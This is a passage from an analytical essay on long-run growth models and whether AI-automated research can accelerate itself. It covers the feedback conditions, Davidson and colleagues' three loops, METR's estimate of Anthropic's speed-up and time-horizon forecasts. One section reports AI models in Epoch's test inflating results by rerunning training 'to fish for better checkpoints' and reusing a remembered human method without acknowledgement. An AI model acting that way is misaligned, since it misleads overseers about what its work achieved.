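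The same reconstruction weakens the case for using population as a stand-in for technology. Doubling income raised English population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points a decade, and half of a plague's effect on population remained a century later. So population can change a lot over a few centuries without any change in technology.

### Coal as the small, fast sector

English coal is a natural candidate for the small, fast-growing sector that Hanson's model predicts before a jump. The growth rates below come from the historian E. A. Wrigley's estimates of energy use in England and Wales, as reproduced by Bouscasse and colleagues.

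| Period | Coal's share of energy at the start | Growth of coal, per year | Growth of other energy, per year | Growth of the total, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1560–1700 | 11% | 1.8% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| 1700–1750 | 50% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 1750–1800 | 61% | 2.1% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| 1800–1850 | 79% | 2.8% | 0.6% | 2.5% |

Coal was growing at close to 2% a year two centuries before British output was, and its share of all energy rose from a tenth to more than nine-tenths by 1850. This much fits Hanson's account, but coal's growth rate was not steady. It slowed in the early 1700s and then rose. By 1750 coal already made up so much of total energy that most of the later acceleration in the total came from faster growth in coal itself.

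### A change of pace around 1693

Yakovenko refitted world population from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found both acceleration and a break. Until about 1700 the data follow

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = \frac{N}{T} + \frac{N^2}{C}$$

where $N$ is population and $T$ and $C$ are constants. While population is small, the first term dominates and growth is exponential. As population rises, the second term takes over and growth becomes hyperbolic. On its own, this curve would have reached infinity in the year 3130. Instead, the data leave it around 1693 for a steeper curve of the same kind, which becomes almost purely hyperbolic and reaches infinity in 2030.

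The published paper gives $T$, the time in which the early population grew by a factor of about 2.7, as 2,080 years in the abstract but 2,800 years throughout the text. *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025), a summary of a talk on the same work, gives about 3,000 years, so 2,080 is probably a typo for 2,800. If $T$ is 2,800 years, the early population doubled about every 1,900 years.

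Between 10,000 BCE and 1693, population rose about 130-fold, or seven doublings, while the fitted growth rate rose by a factor of 2.5, from 0.036% to 0.09% a year. With steady growth, the rate would not have risen, and with the exponent of 0.55 in Roodman's curve, it would have risen by a factor of about 14. The effective exponent over the whole period is about 0.19, which is well inside Garfinkel's interval and closer to steady growth than to Roodman's curve. At the crossover, the fitted rate then jumps from 0.09% to 0.39% with no change in population.

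Yakovenko attributes the jump to the industrial revolution and fossil fuels, and supports this by showing that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere rose in proportion to population from 1700 to 2000. But coal was important in England by 1700 and hardly anywhere else, so it cannot easily explain a fourfold jump in the growth of world population. Crops from the Americas and wider trade fit the date better. Yakovenko also identifies the change of regime by where the points leave the earlier curve, without formally testing for a break, and world population in that period is uncertain by about 25%.

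The data have been diverging from the second curve since 2000. To fit them, Yakovenko replaces the singularity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030 and a fall to 5.82 billion by 2062. That peak is already too low, because world population was about 8.3 billion in October 2026 and still rising. However, Yakovenko used World Bank figures, which are slightly lower than the United Nations ones.

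### The slowdown since the 1960s

The growth rate of world output has fallen since the mid-1960s, while in Roodman's fitted curve it rises. Supporters of a single curve can call this noise, since growth was around 6% a year at the start of the period, far above the curve's 2%. Roodman allows that the slowdown could be a deviation lasting about a century, or that it could be permanent. Alexander attributes it to falling birth rates, which took world population off its hyperbolic path from 1961.

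The forecast keeps moving, which counts against the noise explanation. When Roodman used data only up to 2000, the median date for infinite output was 2031, or 31 years away. With data up to 2019, it was 2047, or 28 years away, so the predicted singularity was only three years closer after 19 years.

If growth comes in modes, a long period without acceleration is normal. American output per head has grown by an average of about 1.7% a year since 1820, which looks like a mode. But Hanson's preferred fit does not explain this steadiness, because it also predicts that the growth rate will keep rising. The steadiness is also puzzling if people are the source of ideas, because American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s.

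People who see growth as a series of S-curves expect it to fade as each set of innovations runs out. The economic historian Anton Howes, commenting on Garfinkel's review, described long-run growth as many separate boosts, each with diminishing effects. Tractors, for example, help the first few hundred farms enormously but the last few very little. On this view, a slowdown means the boosts are coming further apart. Another commenter suggested that the supply of transformative innovations is finite and that most of them came in the last 200 years, in which case the growth rate would be heading toward zero.

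*Additive Growth*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, finds that productivity rises by a fixed amount each year instead of a fixed percentage, and that the amount changes only at rare breaks, in the late 1600s, the early 1800s and around 1930. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2.5 points a year, it grows 2.5% in the first year but only 1.25% after forty years, when it has reached 200. In the growth equation, $r$ is 0 between breaks. On this reading, percentage growth slows without any special cause, but another acceleration would require another break.

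A model in which growth speeds up without diverging does slightly better here than a hyperbola because it predicts a gentler acceleration, but it still predicts that growth would rise when it in fact fell. Ronald Lee's version at least includes a reason for the fall in fertility, since population growth in his model slows as technology advances.

Part of the slowdown could be measurement error, because new kinds of goods make inflation hard to estimate. Erdil gave a 20% chance that growth had not slowed at all since 1960. Even so, the decades since 1960 are the best-measured part of the record, and they are stronger evidence against a simple hyperbola than anything in the premodern data.

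### What the record can support

Better archives would remove only some of the doubt, because estimates differ widely even for England, one of the best-documented countries. In the economic historian Gregory Clark's figures, English productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Bouscasse and colleagues find that it was 96% higher in 1850 than in 1500, and one estimate of the rise in agriculture alone is 162%.

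The choice of measure alone can create or remove a break. Howes cites Clark's comparison of what English wages could buy. Living standards fell after the Middle Ages and passed their old level only in the nineteenth century when measured by the goods a medieval farm labourer bought, but they improved steadily from about 1500 when measured by the goods a middle-class American buys today. A great advance in manufacturing in 1300 would also have barely shown up in total output, because nearly everyone farmed.

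I think the seventeenth century is the best candidate for a real break. English productivity and world population both seem to change pace around then, although American crops may explain much of the change in population, and the English evidence comes from a method that looks for breaks. The data for the ten thousand years before that fit either steady growth or a slow acceleration, and they give little support to Kremer's original curve. A single smooth hyperbola from the first farmers to the present does not fit well at either end.

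Whether history shows one curve or several breaks matters less for forecasts than one might expect. Garfinkel, who leans towards breaks, thinks that if growth has jumped twice, the odds of at least one more jump are better than even. Christiano, who leans towards a single curve, says that, judging from history, growth will "maybe, maybe not" accelerate soon. He considers that enough to reject the assumption that the future will resemble the recent past, and he looks at current developments in technology to judge whether an acceleration is coming.

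## Whether AI research can keep accelerating itself

If AI can do research, progress could again increase the number of researchers, as it did until birth rates fell. Whether growth then speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

### The condition for acceleration

Current models start from an equation for the growth of ideas that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995. If $A$ is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work an AI does with a given amount of computing power, the equation is

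$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta L^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

Here $L$ is research labour and $\theta$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ measures the gain from parallel research. At $\lambda = 1$, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, but the true value is probably lower because researchers duplicate work and wait for one another's results. The exponent $\beta$ measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If $\beta = 0.5$, each doubling of $A$ slows the same number of researchers by 29%.

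Now suppose that AI does all of the research. The amount of labour is then the number of AI researchers that the available computers can run, which is proportional to computing power $C$ times software efficiency $A$. Putting $L = CA$ into the equation gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta C^{\lambda}A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

With a fixed stock of computers, this is the growth equation from the first section with

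$$r = 1 + \lambda - \beta$$

Software alone therefore heads towards a singularity if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$. If $\lambda$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0, $r$ is 2, as in Kremer's simplest model of people and ideas.

A small difference in $\beta$ matters a lot. If $\lambda$ is 0.6, $r$ is 1.1 when $\beta$ is 0.5 and 0.85 when $\beta$ is 0.75. In the table, software efficiency is assumed to triple every year at first, which is roughly its pace over the past decade according to Genewein and colleagues.

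| Improvement in software | r = 1.1 | r = 1 | r = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First thousandfold | 4.5 years | 6.3 years | 11 years |
| Second thousandfold | 2.3 years | 6.3 years | 31 years |
| Third thousandfold | 1.1 years | 6.3 years | 88 years |
| Fourth thousandfold | 7 months | 6.3 years | 247 years |

The curve with $r$ at 1.1 goes to infinity after nine years. With $r$ at 0.85, the same four improvements take almost four centuries.

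A loop too weak to sustain acceleration could still produce a very large burst of improvement, because the exponent doesn't determine how fast research goes when AI first takes over. If AI researchers were ten times as fast as people from the start, every time in the table would shrink to a tenth. Even with $r$ at 0.85, the first thousandfold improvement would then take only 13 months, although the third would take almost nine years.

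### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers usually estimate the ratio $\lambda/\beta$, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research input. If it is above 1, each doubling of AI labour more than doubles efficiency, and the next doubling comes sooner.

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, Forethought, 2025) cites two sets of estimates. Epoch AI found between 0.8 and 3.5 doublings of efficiency per doubling of input across several kinds of software. Davidson and Houlden counted only cognitive input, adjusted for kinds of progress other than efficiency, and estimated 1.2 doublings, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

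Turning these ratios into values of $r$ requires a value for $\lambda$:

| λ/β | r if λ = 0.6 | r if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| 1.2 | 1.10 | 1.17 |
| 3.6 | 1.43 | 1.72 |

The central estimate is just above the threshold, but the range extends far on both sides of it. Davidson and colleagues therefore see about a 50% chance that software progress would accelerate on its own.

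### Software, chip technology and chip production

Davidson and colleagues describe three feedback loops. AI could improve AI software, design better chips, and control robots that build more chip factories. All three loops raise effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software running on it. The table gives their rough estimates, where an order of magnitude is a tenfold rise.

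| Loop | Main delay | Chance of accelerating on its own | Room for growth, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | 12 to 13 |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and print new chips | 65% | 6 |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 80% | 5 |

The case for acceleration is stronger for hardware than for software. Each doubling of hardware research has led to about five doublings of computing power per dollar. The Moore's law figures that Thorstad cites give nearly the same ratio, with each doubling of transistors taking about 14% more research than the one before. The two estimates may share data, however. Counting only cognitive work as input would lower the ratio, but it could fall substantially and still be above 1.

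The argument that chip production could accelerate hardly depends on research. If robots can build every machine that a chip factory requires, including more robots, then doubling the number of robots doubles the rate at which they build new ones. Any improvement in the robots makes growth faster than exponential. Scarce materials would slow this growth, but Davidson and colleagues argue that innovation has more than made up for scarcity in the past. They give the software and chip technology loops together a 75% chance of accelerating, and 90% when chip production is included. These estimates don't account for regulation or war.

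The estimated room for growth is more speculative. For software, it starts from the assumption that the first AI to match top human experts takes $10^{29}$ operations to train. Human learning takes about $10^{24}$, so matching the brain's efficiency would be worth five orders of magnitude. Davidson and colleagues then guess that another seven might be possible, with very wide uncertainty. (The paper's summary gives a total of 13.)

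Chips could improve about a hundredfold within current technology and a millionfold near Landauer's limit, a physical bound on the energy efficiency of ordinary computing. Chip production could grow by five orders of magnitude using the energy available on Earth, and capturing all of the sun's output would add nine more.

These numbers seem less extreme when translated into capabilities. In recent years, a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 took about a thousandfold increase in effective compute. If that relationship holds, all the remaining improvements in software would produce about four such jumps, those in chip technology two more, and the remaining growth in chip production on Earth a little under two.

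### One surge or several

The three loops could run into one another smoothly or produce separate surges. The delays suggest a rough rule that the faster the software surge, the more likely a slower period is to follow. Twelve orders of magnitude of room for improvement is about 40 doublings. If software alone doubled effective compute every week, that room would run out in about nine months, long before anyone could finish a new chip factory. At one doubling a month, it would last more than three years, and new factories could open while software was still improving.

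Davidson and colleagues find three scenarios fairly plausible. In the gradual scenario, software and chip technology cannot accelerate by themselves, so growth starts at about the pace of 2020–2024 and speeds up as factories multiply. In the bumpy scenario, software improves rapidly by about three orders of magnitude before the surge fades, and slower hardware surges follow. In the rapid scenario, software improves by six orders of magnitude or more within months, and the resulting AI shortens hardware delays so much that the next surge begins before the first has visibly faded.

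The rapid scenario requires AI to shorten physical work as well as thinking. A better design can reduce the number of steps in building a factory, but people or robots still have to make, move and install the machines. Davidson and colleagues reply that the fastest parts of each loop will be automated first and that the resulting progress will shorten the slower parts. This seems more convincing for chip design, where manufacturers can start printing new designs within weeks, than for building whole factories.

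Growth may continue during a slow period between surges rather than plateau. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. If that continued, effective compute would double every six months even without software progress. The overall curve would look like Hanson's growth modes if the growth rate between surges stayed steady, and like Kurzweil's stacked S-curves if investment largely stopped during the wait for new factories.

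### Experiments need computers too

The equation for $r$ leaves out an important input, computing power. AI researchers need it for their experiments as well as for their own thinking, so extra researchers may end up waiting for the same chips.

How much this matters depends on how well labour can replace experiments. Economists often use the Cobb-Douglas formula, in which each input contributes through a fixed power. Cotra assumes as a simple case that labour and experimental compute matter equally, so that progress depends on the square root of each. If experimental compute is fixed, the exponent on AI labour halves and

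$$r = 1 + \frac{\lambda}{2} - \beta$$

In the earlier example with $\lambda = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.5$, $r$ falls from 1.1 to 0.8, and the singularity disappears. Some estimates already account for this limit. Davidson and Houlden's figure of 1.2, for example, refers to cognitive input alone, so halving it would count the limit twice.

The limit is much harsher if experiments are essential and ideas cannot replace them. The CES formula from the section on growth modes covers this case when its power $a$ is negative. With equal weights on labour $L$ and experimental compute $K$, each measured relative to its starting level, the pace of research is

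$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^a + \tfrac{1}{2}K^a\right)^{1/a}$$

If $K$ stays at 1 and $a$ is −1, ten times the labour makes research 1.8 times as fast, and unlimited labour makes it only twice as fast. Unlimited labour makes research at most four times as fast if $a = -\tfrac{1}{2}$, and at most 16 times as fast if $a = -\tfrac{1}{4}$. In all these cases, more AI labour gives a one-off jump in the pace and then stops helping.

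One reply is that better software also lets researchers run more experiments on the same chips. If doubling efficiency doubles the number of useful experiments each chip can run, both inputs grow with $A$, and the original formula for $r$ applies again. This works for experiments on small models, but it fails if researchers can only test an idea properly at the scale of the largest current models, because those keep growing.

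AI could also learn more from each experiment by choosing better ones, a skill forecasters call research taste. Better taste would weaken the bottleneck without removing it, since even a perfect researcher has to test several good ideas to find out which one works.

Evidence from inside a leading company could settle some of this, but little of it is public. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's autumn 2026 study of Anthropic found no obvious bottlenecks that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding.

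Moll and Imas expect the main delays to occur in the wider economy, so their forecast of modest output growth is compatible with very fast progress inside AI companies.

### The work AI cannot yet do

The equation for $r$ also assumes that AI does all of the research. Any step left to people becomes a fixed bottleneck of the kind Thorstad warned about. But Genewein and colleagues argue that as AI makes other cognitive work cheap, the remaining human tasks become the bottleneck, which raises the incentive to automate them.

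In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe Epoch AI's test of whether AI could already handle a research project from beginning to end. The task was to invent a training method that matched a recent human one the AI had never seen. In the human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. The models had to come up with ideas, program them, run the experiments and interpret the results.

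Neither method came close to matching the human one. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's improvement, but it made training much slower. Epoch put the figure at 15% after adjusting for the slowdown and excluding gains outside the rules. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also reported inflated results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described its own repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". This behaviour is also a bottleneck, because people then have to check every result, and a faster AI doesn't speed up their checking.

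Results from newer models showed that a lack of ideas was not the only obstacle. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had probably been trained on the human paper, and both showed signs of remembering it, but neither fully matched the original. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but stopped after several failed experiments.

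The test covers a single invention, and a different paper might have been easier or harder. It also measures AI working alone, which is not how companies use it. A human researcher who supplies the idea and notices suspicious results might get far more out of the same model. Owen and Bye add that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

### How METR measured the speed-up at Anthropic

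The best evidence on AI working alongside people is the assessment of Anthropic that METR published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and use of AI.

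The central measurement is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Unreleased models matter here because, as Mowshowitz notes, the scores of public models alone could be explained by one large step, when Anthropic's Mythos models arrived, with no lasting change of pace.

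METR's overall estimate for well-specified tasks is about twice the earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. This range is wider than the confidence interval because the interval covers only noise around the chosen lines, and other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. To explain the gap, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

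METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, which agrees with Epoch's test.

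Outsiders cannot check the attribution to AI because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Some of the remaining evidence suggests other causes. dprkay notes that two of the eleven researchers quoted in the assessment mentioned hiring as a major factor, and that another preferred a non-AI explanation, though Anthropic redacted that explanation too.

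METR took no payment, and the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes it as a nonprofit that runs on donations. This makes its judgement more credible than a company's own claim, but few people have seen the evidence behind that judgement.

### A second speed-up or a late first one

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a comment thread still active after METR's assessment, the forum writer nostalgebraist proposes a simpler explanation for the change of slope. The best scores on the ordinary Epoch Capabilities Index also began rising about twice as fast in 2024, almost entirely because of OpenAI, which had introduced models trained to reason at length before answering. Anthropic's scores showed no such change until late 2025.

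So each company sped up once, by a factor of about two, and the frontier did not speed up twice. Nobody credited OpenAI's acceleration to AI coding assistants, which were too weak at the time. Anthropic may have reached the same improvement in training a year later. This would also help explain why the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes every developer.

The argument is persuasive for the benchmark trend, which is most of what the public can see, but it does not address the redacted evidence. It also does not rule out a mixture of causes. A one-off improvement in late 2025 followed by growing help from AI would fit METR's view of the timing. dprkay suggests something similar, with progress about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and twice as fast only recently.

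### What a doubling requires of researchers

If AI caused most of the acceleration, it must have sped up research work by much more than a factor of two. Cotra reaches this conclusion by working backwards from the result in three steps.

The first concerns software, which must supply the whole increase in effective compute growth because training compute did not speed up. On Genewein and colleagues' figures, training compute grows fourfold a year and software efficiency threefold, so effective compute grows twelvefold. Doubling that exponential growth rate means growing 144-fold a year. If training compute still grows fourfold, software has to improve 36-fold a year, which is 3.3 times its old exponential growth rate. Cotra's own assumptions give 2.5 to 3 times, and she uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

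If labour and experimental compute matter equally, the labour required rises with the square of the speed-up in software progress, so making progress 2 to 3 times faster takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.

The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. Cotra's final estimate is roughly tenfold. Anthropic staff informally report about twelvefold, which Cotra finds surprisingly close.

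The match is encouraging, but both numbers are rough. Self-reports can easily be too high, and the calculation could have given half or twice as much. A tenfold increase is hard to reconcile with Epoch's test, unless AI now does nearly all of the time-consuming work while people make the few decisions it handles badly. If the rest of the work has to wait for those decisions, a tenfold increase is possible only if they take no more than a tenth of the time the whole job once took.

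The same reasoning gives some evidence against the harshest compute bottleneck. In the CES example with $a$ at −1, extra labour could at most double the pace of software progress while experimental compute stayed on its old path. If AI labour is making software improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast, that limit is too low. Milder bottlenecks, with limits of fourfold or sixteenfold, remain possible.

### Forecasts of a superhuman researcher in 2027

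METR's result surprised forecasters who already expected fast progress. Ryan Greenblatt, whom Mowshowitz quotes, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, revised its forecasts five days after METR published.

Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI alone now speeds up Anthropic's progress to 1.7 times its historical rate, which puts the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Taking 80% of the extra 0.9 in METR's slope would give about the same speed-up. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November 2026.

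The group now thinks that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. A company reaches this milestone roughly when it would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Previously, the group's most bullish member, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave it a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The group's members also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

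Several methods lead to similar dates:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |
| Straight-line extrapolation of AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolation of AI's effect on research per point of the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolation of Anthropic's data on how much research it has automated | Late 2027 |
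| Exponential extrapolation of the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The agreement is weaker support than five independent forecasts would be, because most of the methods rely on Anthropic's own data or on METR's interpretation of it. The February date also comes from only the small fraction of the model's runs that were extreme enough to match the new evidence. Since the model had just made a large error, it may also be wrong about what happens next in those runs. Adding the condition that the speed-up was only 1.2 times in May moves the dates later. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the model's error but reached no strong conclusion.

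The simple extrapolations still deserve attention, because most of them give a date of 2027 even though they ignore any further acceleration from automation. That date would be too early if the last parts of research prove much harder to automate than the first, which Epoch's test makes plausible.

### Two growth rates and many possible curves

If METR's measurements are right, a doubling of the growth rate rules out steady growth at the old pace, but it is very weak evidence about where growth is heading. If Anthropic's progress is hyperbolic, a curve fitted to the average growth rates before and after October 2025 puts the singularity around August 2027 for a doubling, in mid-2030 for a 1.3-fold increase, and in January 2027 for a tripling. Two averages can always produce such a date, so the calculation shows only how sensitive the date is to the size of the increase.

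The fit also gives an $r$ of about 1.17, with a range of 1.08 to 1.22, if effective compute had been growing tenfold a year before the acceleration. This matches the upper conversion of Davidson and Houlden's central estimate, but the match means little because a single step in October 2025, followed by steady growth at twice the old rate, would produce the same two averages without a singularity.

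The condition that $\lambda$ must exceed $\beta$ applies only once AI does the research. Until then, progress can speed up simply because AI is taking over a larger share of the work. Davidson and colleagues describe this as an initial speed-up that can fade if the feedback is too weak. In the example with $r$ at 0.85, growth could accelerate for years while people handed tasks over to AI, then start to slow down soon after they handed over the last one. Even a second doubling of the pace would therefore not show that the loop can sustain itself.

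People could also choose to end the loop. Chan and Huamani report that during METR's assessment, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve AI more slowly. The equation for $r$ leaves out decisions by companies or governments to slow down, just as the doomsday equation left out parents' choices.

The competing explanations for the faster rise in Anthropic's scores predict different results by late 2027. If Anthropic merely caught up with an improvement that OpenAI had already made, its scores should still be rising at about twice the old rate, or more slowly. If AI is increasingly doing the research, the rise should have sped up again by then, and other companies that use AI in the same way should show a similar change.

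## What measured AI progress shows so far

The public record of AI progress is short, and most of the useful measurements date from 2023 or later. The record clearly shows that growth has sped up once. It is much harder to tell whether growth will keep speeding up, because the latest AI systems are becoming too capable for the tests to measure.

### The time horizon since 2019

METR calculates its time horizons from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks whose results a program can check. It pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts. Each AI attempts every task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which the AI cheated the scoring.

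The human testers had much less background knowledge than someone who does similar work every day. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours. Length also predicts success only roughly. GPT-5's time horizon was a little over two hours on METR's original tasks. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

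The original fit, for 2019 to 2025, gave a doubling time of 196 days (interval 162 to 223), which METR rounds to seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 revision, found the same figure for the whole period but only 131 days (interval 107 to 161) for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024.

Part of that change came from the revision. Before it, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. METR then expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228, switched testing software and re-estimated only some of the models. The time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% and GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. METR attributes the changes in individual time horizons mainly to random noise and the new tasks, which it thinks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The full-period rate still looks too slow for recent years on either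 set of tasks.

| Model | Release | Time horizon at 50% success | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| GPT-4, later version | November 2023 | 3.6 minutes | 1.6 to 7.5 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3 to 10 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
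| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). In January 2026, Cotra forecast a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 was measured at 12 hours, half the central forecast. Cotra didn't take that figure literally, because the AI could already do nearly all of the test tasks. By May, METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

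In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues at METR published an update with much longer tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. That is about 110 days, nearly twice the pace of 2019–2025. In January, METR had found a shorter doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024, though the two figures come from different tasks.

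### Epoch's search for an acceleration

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI tested whether the speed-up also appears on other measures. It used four: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index combining several mathematics tests, and an index from WeirdML V2, which is a set of unusual machine learning problems.

Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line, which for the logarithm of the time horizon means a constant doubling time. Another used two separate lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models. A third allowed one break at a date estimated from the data. Four more bent upwards without diverging, and the last was a hyperbola that went to infinity at a finite date.

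Epoch tested how well each curve predicted later readings. It fitted the curve to the early data, measured the errors over the next six months, added one more reading and repeated the process. It then left out readings in turn to check whether a different curve would predict best.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. On those three, using separate lines for ordinary and reasoning models performed best overall. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

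Scores on WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted them best. The benchmark gives an AI only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. The series also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a change in the trend.

The break is more convincing because it doesn't depend on human task times. Time horizons can jump between 2 and 30 minutes without any sudden gain in ability, and they crossed most of that range between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. However, Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each AI's ability directly from its successes and failures, and after rescaling, these estimates were almost identical to METR's time horizons. The ECI and Epoch's mathematics index don't use human times either.

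A straight line before reasoning models and a steeper one after them looks like a change of growth mode, but it could also be the early part of a new S-curve. Epoch already knew which models could reason when it chose the groups, which gives the two lines an advantage over the smooth curves in a comparison of fit. The result is therefore good evidence that progress sped up in 2024, but weaker evidence about the shape of that speed-up.

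### The S-curve forecast and its record

In February 2026, Ge and colleagues argued that time horizons could be heading for a plateau. Their simplest S-curve put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. Their other model is the product of S-curves described earlier, with one for base models and one for reasoning:

$$h = \gamma_1\,u(t)\,\big(1 + \gamma_2\,v(t)\big)$$

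Here $h$ is the time horizon, $u$ is the ability of the base model, and $v$ is the extra ability from reasoning training, which is zero for models without that training. The constants $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ set the size of each contribution. In the fit, the inflection point for base models fell in November 2024, just after the first reasoning model appeared, and the one for reasoning fell in June 2026.

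On this account, reasoning kept the time horizon rising as base models improved more slowly. The time horizon would level off soon after mid-2026 without another breakthrough of similar size.

Ge and colleagues found that S-curves fitted far better than exponentials within this two-part model, with an average squared error of 204 against 2,875. The gap is weaker evidence for S-curves than it looks, because a model with two exponentials can reproduce METR's single exponential, which had an error of only 340, by making the reasoning term negligible. The error of 2,875 therefore reflects a fitting method that minimised something other than squared error, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge in general terms.

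The simple S-curve failed first. Its inflection point was in June 2025, when the leading time horizons on METR's original tasks were about 100 minutes, and its ceiling was about twice that. Opus 4.5 reached 289 minutes on the same tasks in November 2025, although its interval was wide enough to leave some doubt about whether it had passed the ceiling. The whole interval for Opus 4.6 is above the ceiling.

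The two-part model was not accurate for much longer. Its projection stayed close to METR's seven-month exponential until July 2026, when that exponential would have reached about six hours. An S-curve past its inflection point can grow less than twofold, so the product of two can grow less than fourfold. The model's ceiling is therefore about 24 hours, below the working week reported for GPT-6 Astra. The newer tasks make the comparison inexact, but Opus 4.6 had already reached 12 hours in February, about double the July projection.

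METR's exponential forecast, in which the time horizon doubles every seven months, also underestimated how fast the horizon would grow in 2026. METR had warned against fitting S-curves to data from before any visible slowdown, because small changes in the data can then greatly change the estimated ceiling.

The failed forecast doesn't refute the broader idea that progress is a series of S-curves. A new method may have started another curve, and reasoning may have a higher ceiling than the fit suggested. But if every predicted plateau that fails to appear is counted as a new breakthrough, the hypothesis can't be tested until someone defines a breakthrough in advance.

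### Three descriptions of the same readings

The eight readings in the table are enough for a rough comparison of three descriptions. One has a single steady doubling time. Another has two steady rates with a break between them. In the third, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first of these shrinking doublings takes four months, the total time for infinitely many is

$$4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + \dots = \frac{4}{1 - 0.9} = 40 \text{ months}$$

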